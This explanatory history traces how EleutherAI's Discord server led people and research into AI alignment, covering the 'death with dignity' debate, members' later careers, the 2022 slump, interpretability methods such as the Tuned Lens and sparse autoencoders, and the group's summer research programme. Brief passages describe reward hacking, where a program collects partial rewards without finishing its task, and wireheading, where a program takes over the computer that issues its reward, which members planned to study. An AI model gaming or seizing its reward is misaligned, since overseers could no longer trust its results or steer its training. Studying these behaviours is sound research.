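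Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from assuming whatever would make their plans work. A person may reason that everyone is doomed unless some hopeful assumption is true, and so act as if it were. People rarely stop at one such assumption. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, have about a 0.03% chance of all being true, so a plan that needs all five is of little use. If an unexpected chance of survival did appear, he thought, people who had kept facing the facts would be best placed to use it.

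AI_WAIFU (Curtis Huebner) rejected the idea with an expletive in a prominent reply. AI_WAIFU said that, whatever the odds, adopting this goal was emotionally the same as giving up and would make a person fight less hard. AI_WAIFU ended by promising to make a plan, play anime soundtracks and get to work. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought the disagreement was about motivation, not the probability of disaster, and advised people to use whichever attitude worked for them.

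Leahy defended Yudkowsky in the interview with Trazzi. He said people like AI_WAIFU saw no value in any future where humanity lost, while he preferred to give some credit for coming close. He compared this to reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for partial progress. Leahy expected to fail and found it healthier to take satisfaction in good work with friends. He also thought this attitude protected people from desperate schemes, and that few people can predict consequences well enough to justify drastic acts.

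AI_WAIFU was commenting on motivation and didn't say that losing futures are worthless, so Leahy was partly answering a view AI_WAIFU hadn't expressed. Partial credit also causes a known problem in reinforcement learning: a program can learn to collect the small rewards without finishing the task. A researcher who counts dignity points could similarly settle for work that only looks like progress. Yudkowsky's definition guards against this in principle, because only a real improvement in the odds counts, but nobody can measure those odds.

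Some people accepted the grim forecast but disliked the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called it depressing and expressed doubt that it would help people improve the odds. In card games, an "out" is a card that could turn a losing hand into a winning one.

Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the forecast itself, arguing in a 2023 essay that AI would be easy to control, partly because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Both had taken part in EleutherAI's server, but the essay gave their own views. Access to the numbers is an advantage, but developers must also know which ones to change, and interpretability researchers are still working on that.

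Yudkowsky had predicted that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end. After the release of ChatGPT, however, MIRI saw a "glimmer of hope" in policymakers' growing discussion of extinction risk. It moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communication. Its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

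## How people and research moved from the server into alignment

### From reading along to finding a job

Many people who wrote about joining EleutherAI's server came for reasons other than alignment. Laurence Golding, a bored web developer, followed a link from Reddit and spent the next month collecting and processing training data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, only read the channels at first, but about five months later was helping to develop GPT-NeoX, writing papers and maintaining the group's website.

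The accounts EleutherAI collected in its first-year retrospective describe an informal route into research. Newcomers read the channels, asked questions, and either took on a task that a project needed or started their own project. Contributors became co-authors and could list EleutherAI as their affiliation even though it did not employ them. The papers and friendships helped some of them find work.

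Shivanshu Purohit, who said the server first drew his attention to AI safety, followed nearly all of this route. He heard of EleutherAI during a paper discussion on another Discord server, watched for a while and then joined in. By mid-2021 he had his first stable job, which he attributed largely to friends from the server. He and Hailey Schoelkopf later did much of the work on Pythia, and he then helped lead the new institute. Nora Belrose also came in through a project channel.

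Purohit's is also the only one of the eighteen testimonies in EleutherAI's two retrospectives in which someone says the server first got them interested in alignment. Wes Brown, who had been looking for AI storytelling software, moved into machine-learning infrastructure. Connor Leahy and Leo Gao were already worried about AI when they founded the group. Alignment researcher Alex Turner, known online as TurnTrout, listed alignment discussion among the server's attractions, along with capabilities discussion, memes and geese.

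The contributors were reflecting on their time with EleutherAI in general, so some may have changed their minds about alignment without mentioning it. Still, one clear case is weak evidence about a whole community. A better test would be to ask alignment researchers how they entered the field and what they would have done without the server. EleutherAI reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers, but does not say how many took up alignment because of EleutherAI.

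### Where the founders went

In his 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi, Leahy said that five core people had changed jobs as a direct consequence of EleutherAI, and that four of them had gone into alignment. The five don't include core people who stayed in their old jobs, a distinction Trazzi lost when he wrote of "four of the five core people" in his estimate of the group's benefits. The count also doesn't show what people believed beforehand. If Leahy was counting himself and Gao, at least two of the four had needed no persuading. He also said that several professors, whom he did not name, had come to the server out of interest in scaling and had become convinced that alignment was important.

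Other members left for different kinds of work. Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research, while Ben Wang, who had trained GPT-J, went there to work on language models. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, a lab that made tools for training models on human preferences. Stability AI, an image-generation company, hired most of the people with experience in that field. The skills members learned on the server were useful for alignment, but companies building more capable systems also wanted them.

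Leahy founded the company Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour in response to the limits of volunteer work. During the pandemic, people with little else to do had been willing to fix bugs and collect data. Once they had jobs and social lives again, the boring tasks often went undone. In the autumn of 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of the software company GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI. He gave it money, met Leahy for coffee in Germany and asked him whether he had ever thought of starting a company.

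Conjecture opened in London in March 2022, with Friedman among its investors. Its founders and early staff were mostly former EleutherAI members. It began with eight people and had 18 full-time staff by the time EleutherAI published its second retrospective. It also ran Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers.

Leahy said a single LessWrong post had brought Conjecture more good applicants than it could afford to hire. If other alignment organisations were in the same position, the field had fewer paid jobs than interested people. Persuading another engineer to care about alignment would have achieved less than Leahy hoped unless there was also money to hire them.

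In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he now focuses on policy as US Executive Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that aims to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Like MIRI, he has largely moved from technical research to persuading governments.

Black went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. His profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes his work at the institute on testing how well AI agents can act without human help. By June 2026 he had also posted research from the institute's Model Transparency team, including a post introducing vLLM-Lens, a tool for reading and altering a model's activations. The tool ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single graphics processor.

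Gao was still at OpenAI in November 2025, when Gao, Rajaram and colleagues published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The paper presented a new way to make a model's inner workings easier to understand.

### The slump of 2022

These departures left almost no research on the server. After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, EleutherAI went through what it later called an identity crisis, from roughly April to July. Former leaders had left for paid jobs, and the remaining active members worked mainly on projects that other groups organised. Others followed the research elsewhere, which left even less on the server to attract newcomers. Some members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. The group gives no activity figures for these months, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its decline.

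Alignment work suffered in particular because many of its researchers had gone to Conjecture and OpenAI. The reading groups and discussions continued, but EleutherAI could do little alignment research apart from interpretability, so people persuaded by the discussions would have found few projects to join.

Like Leahy, Stella Biderman concluded that the group was too disorganised to keep people. It was training volunteers for very well-paid work and then asking them to do it for free. She had offers from language-model companies but wanted to continue doing open research. She thought people had come to the server to watch researchers at work and talk to them, so the solution was to get projects running in public again.

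Besides opening the Pythia channel, Biderman persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run their own projects on the server, one on text models and the other on image generation. Two of the three projects that restarted activity were therefore not about alignment, which fits Leahy's view that people came for the models. Biderman also helped contributors find money to work part-time, and Stability AI supported the group. Her earlier work with BigScience had been part of the drift towards outside projects, but it now brought in new collaborators, including Schoelkopf.

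When EleutherAI announced its non-profit institute in March 2023, it said that most contributors could not do advanced research in their spare time while working forty hours a week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. Leahy gave up his leadership role but joined the board of directors, and the server stayed open to the public.

The group also started alignment projects besides interpretability, including one on wireheading, in which a reinforcement learning program takes over the computer that issues its reward. A capable program might do this because that computer is part of the same world as the program, although textbook diagrams show the program and its environment as separate boxes, with the reward arriving from outside. Members planned to adapt Minetest, an open-source game engine for worlds made of blocks, to look for this behaviour.

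### Research that passed through the channels

The Tuned Lens came from within the community. In early 2022 Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist developed it as an improvement on nostalgebraist's earlier logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers and turns only the last layer's activations into a prediction. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The result can be misleading because earlier layers may encode information differently. The Tuned Lens therefore first converts a layer's activations, h, into

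Ah + b,

where researchers train the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer, so that the resulting prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. They can then watch the prediction take shape from layer to layer.

Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled until Belrose took it over. Without a public channel, a newcomer might never have found unfinished work like this.

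Research on sparse autoencoders, by contrast, had begun elsewhere. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in the server's channel for community research projects, and Cunningham's group moved its work there. They were addressing a basic difficulty of interpretability, which is that a single number inside a model may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations, x, in terms of a much larger set of features, each of which should ideally have one meaning:

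x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f (zero or more) measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. If x̂ stands for the right-hand side, a common training method minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises heavy use of features. With a suitable λ, nearly all the f values are zero for any given word, and a researcher can guess what a feature means by reading the passages where it is strong.

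The work led to the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. When Biderman mentioned it in a forum comment about EleutherAI's Open Philanthropy grant, another commenter questioned whether EleutherAI could claim it. The commenter thought people at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had done most of the work. The paper included thanks to EleutherAI for computing power, but it also included similar thanks to OpenAI for access to GPT-4. Biderman replied that the project had moved to the server in June and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation.

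An EleutherAI affiliation is weak evidence that the project began there, since EleutherAI offers one to any volunteer on a project it organises. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture had also studied sparse autoencoders before it turned to building systems that imitate human reasoning. EleutherAI can therefore fairly claim to have hosted and supplied the project, but not to have started it. It kept contributing after the paper, when the subject got its own channel and more than half a dozen people were working on Cunningham's next two ideas.

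Researchers still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, though they also question how reliable the features are. One project in this year's *Summer of Open AI Research*, EleutherAI's programme for people new to research, examines whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same features, because earlier results conflict. The project descriptions do not mention the Tuned Lens. This may mean that interest has moved to other methods, but one programme's list is weak evidence.

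Gao raised another limitation in a talk to an ML Perf reading group, probably the one on EleutherAI's server. According to a listener's notes, sparse autoencoders identify features within a layer but do not show how features in one layer lead to features in the next. Related methods try to predict one layer from another, but their errors build up. Gao and colleagues instead trained models in which most weights (connection strengths) were zero from the start. Each neuron then has few connections, and the part of the model that performs a simple task is often small enough to draw on a whiteboard. The team acknowledged in a forum post about the paper that such models are so expensive to train and run that developers will probably never build the most advanced systems this way.

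Quintin Pope and his collaborators recruited helpers on the server for research they had already planned. In a forum post, they invited readers to a new channel, #ai-supervisors, which had two projects. The first would collect many responses from two language models, sort them automatically and highlight surprising differences. A researcher could then see how fine-tuning had changed a model without knowing in advance what to look for. For the second, they wanted about 300 test examples for each of five skills, such as predicting which events might change a model's values. Work on understanding the effects of fine-tuning continues. One of the 2026 summer projects measures how prompts shift a model's preferences, in the hope of predicting those effects with fewer resources.

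The server's part in the ELK contest is harder to trace, because EleutherAI names neither the members who won awards nor their proposals. The awards are good evidence that capable alignment researchers used the server, but those researchers may have had their ideas before they joined.

### Entry today

EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it still runs most of its work through the public server. The group now asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". They can still read along as Hallahan did, but the rule discourages the beginner's questions that newcomers used to ask next.

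Members noticed the resulting gap in 2025, when people with no research experience kept arriving and offering to help. A conversation in #off-topic led to the first Summer of Open AI Research that August. The organisers put it together quickly and without a budget. They expected about 100 applications but received more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects on subjects from interpretability to music. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants, about 70%, were still active at the end.

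EleutherAI reported these figures in a May 2026 retrospective. By then the programme had led to at least four conference workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved. The papers covered piano music, audio compression, how image models handle space, and a method for reducing false statements by language models. Only the last is close to alignment. One participant, Charles R. W., went on to a fellowship at MATS and thought the summer project had made the difference to how his application looked. EleutherAI did not report in the retrospective how many others moved into alignment work, and it chose which participants to quote, as it did with the older testimonies.

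The 2026 programme had 16 projects, nine of them listed under interpretability, three under safety and four under applications. The project descriptions list between 26 and 71 places in total, so the programme was probably much smaller than the first. Nearly every project required programming in Python, and some expected 20 to 30 hours of work a week. Three workshop papers have come out of the programme so far. Two are about astronomy, and the third is about better ways to choose inoculation prompts, which are instructions used during fine-tuning to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait.

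Participants choose a project when they apply, so someone who comes to build a singing synthesiser might learn about the safety projects only from the short talks the groups give each other.
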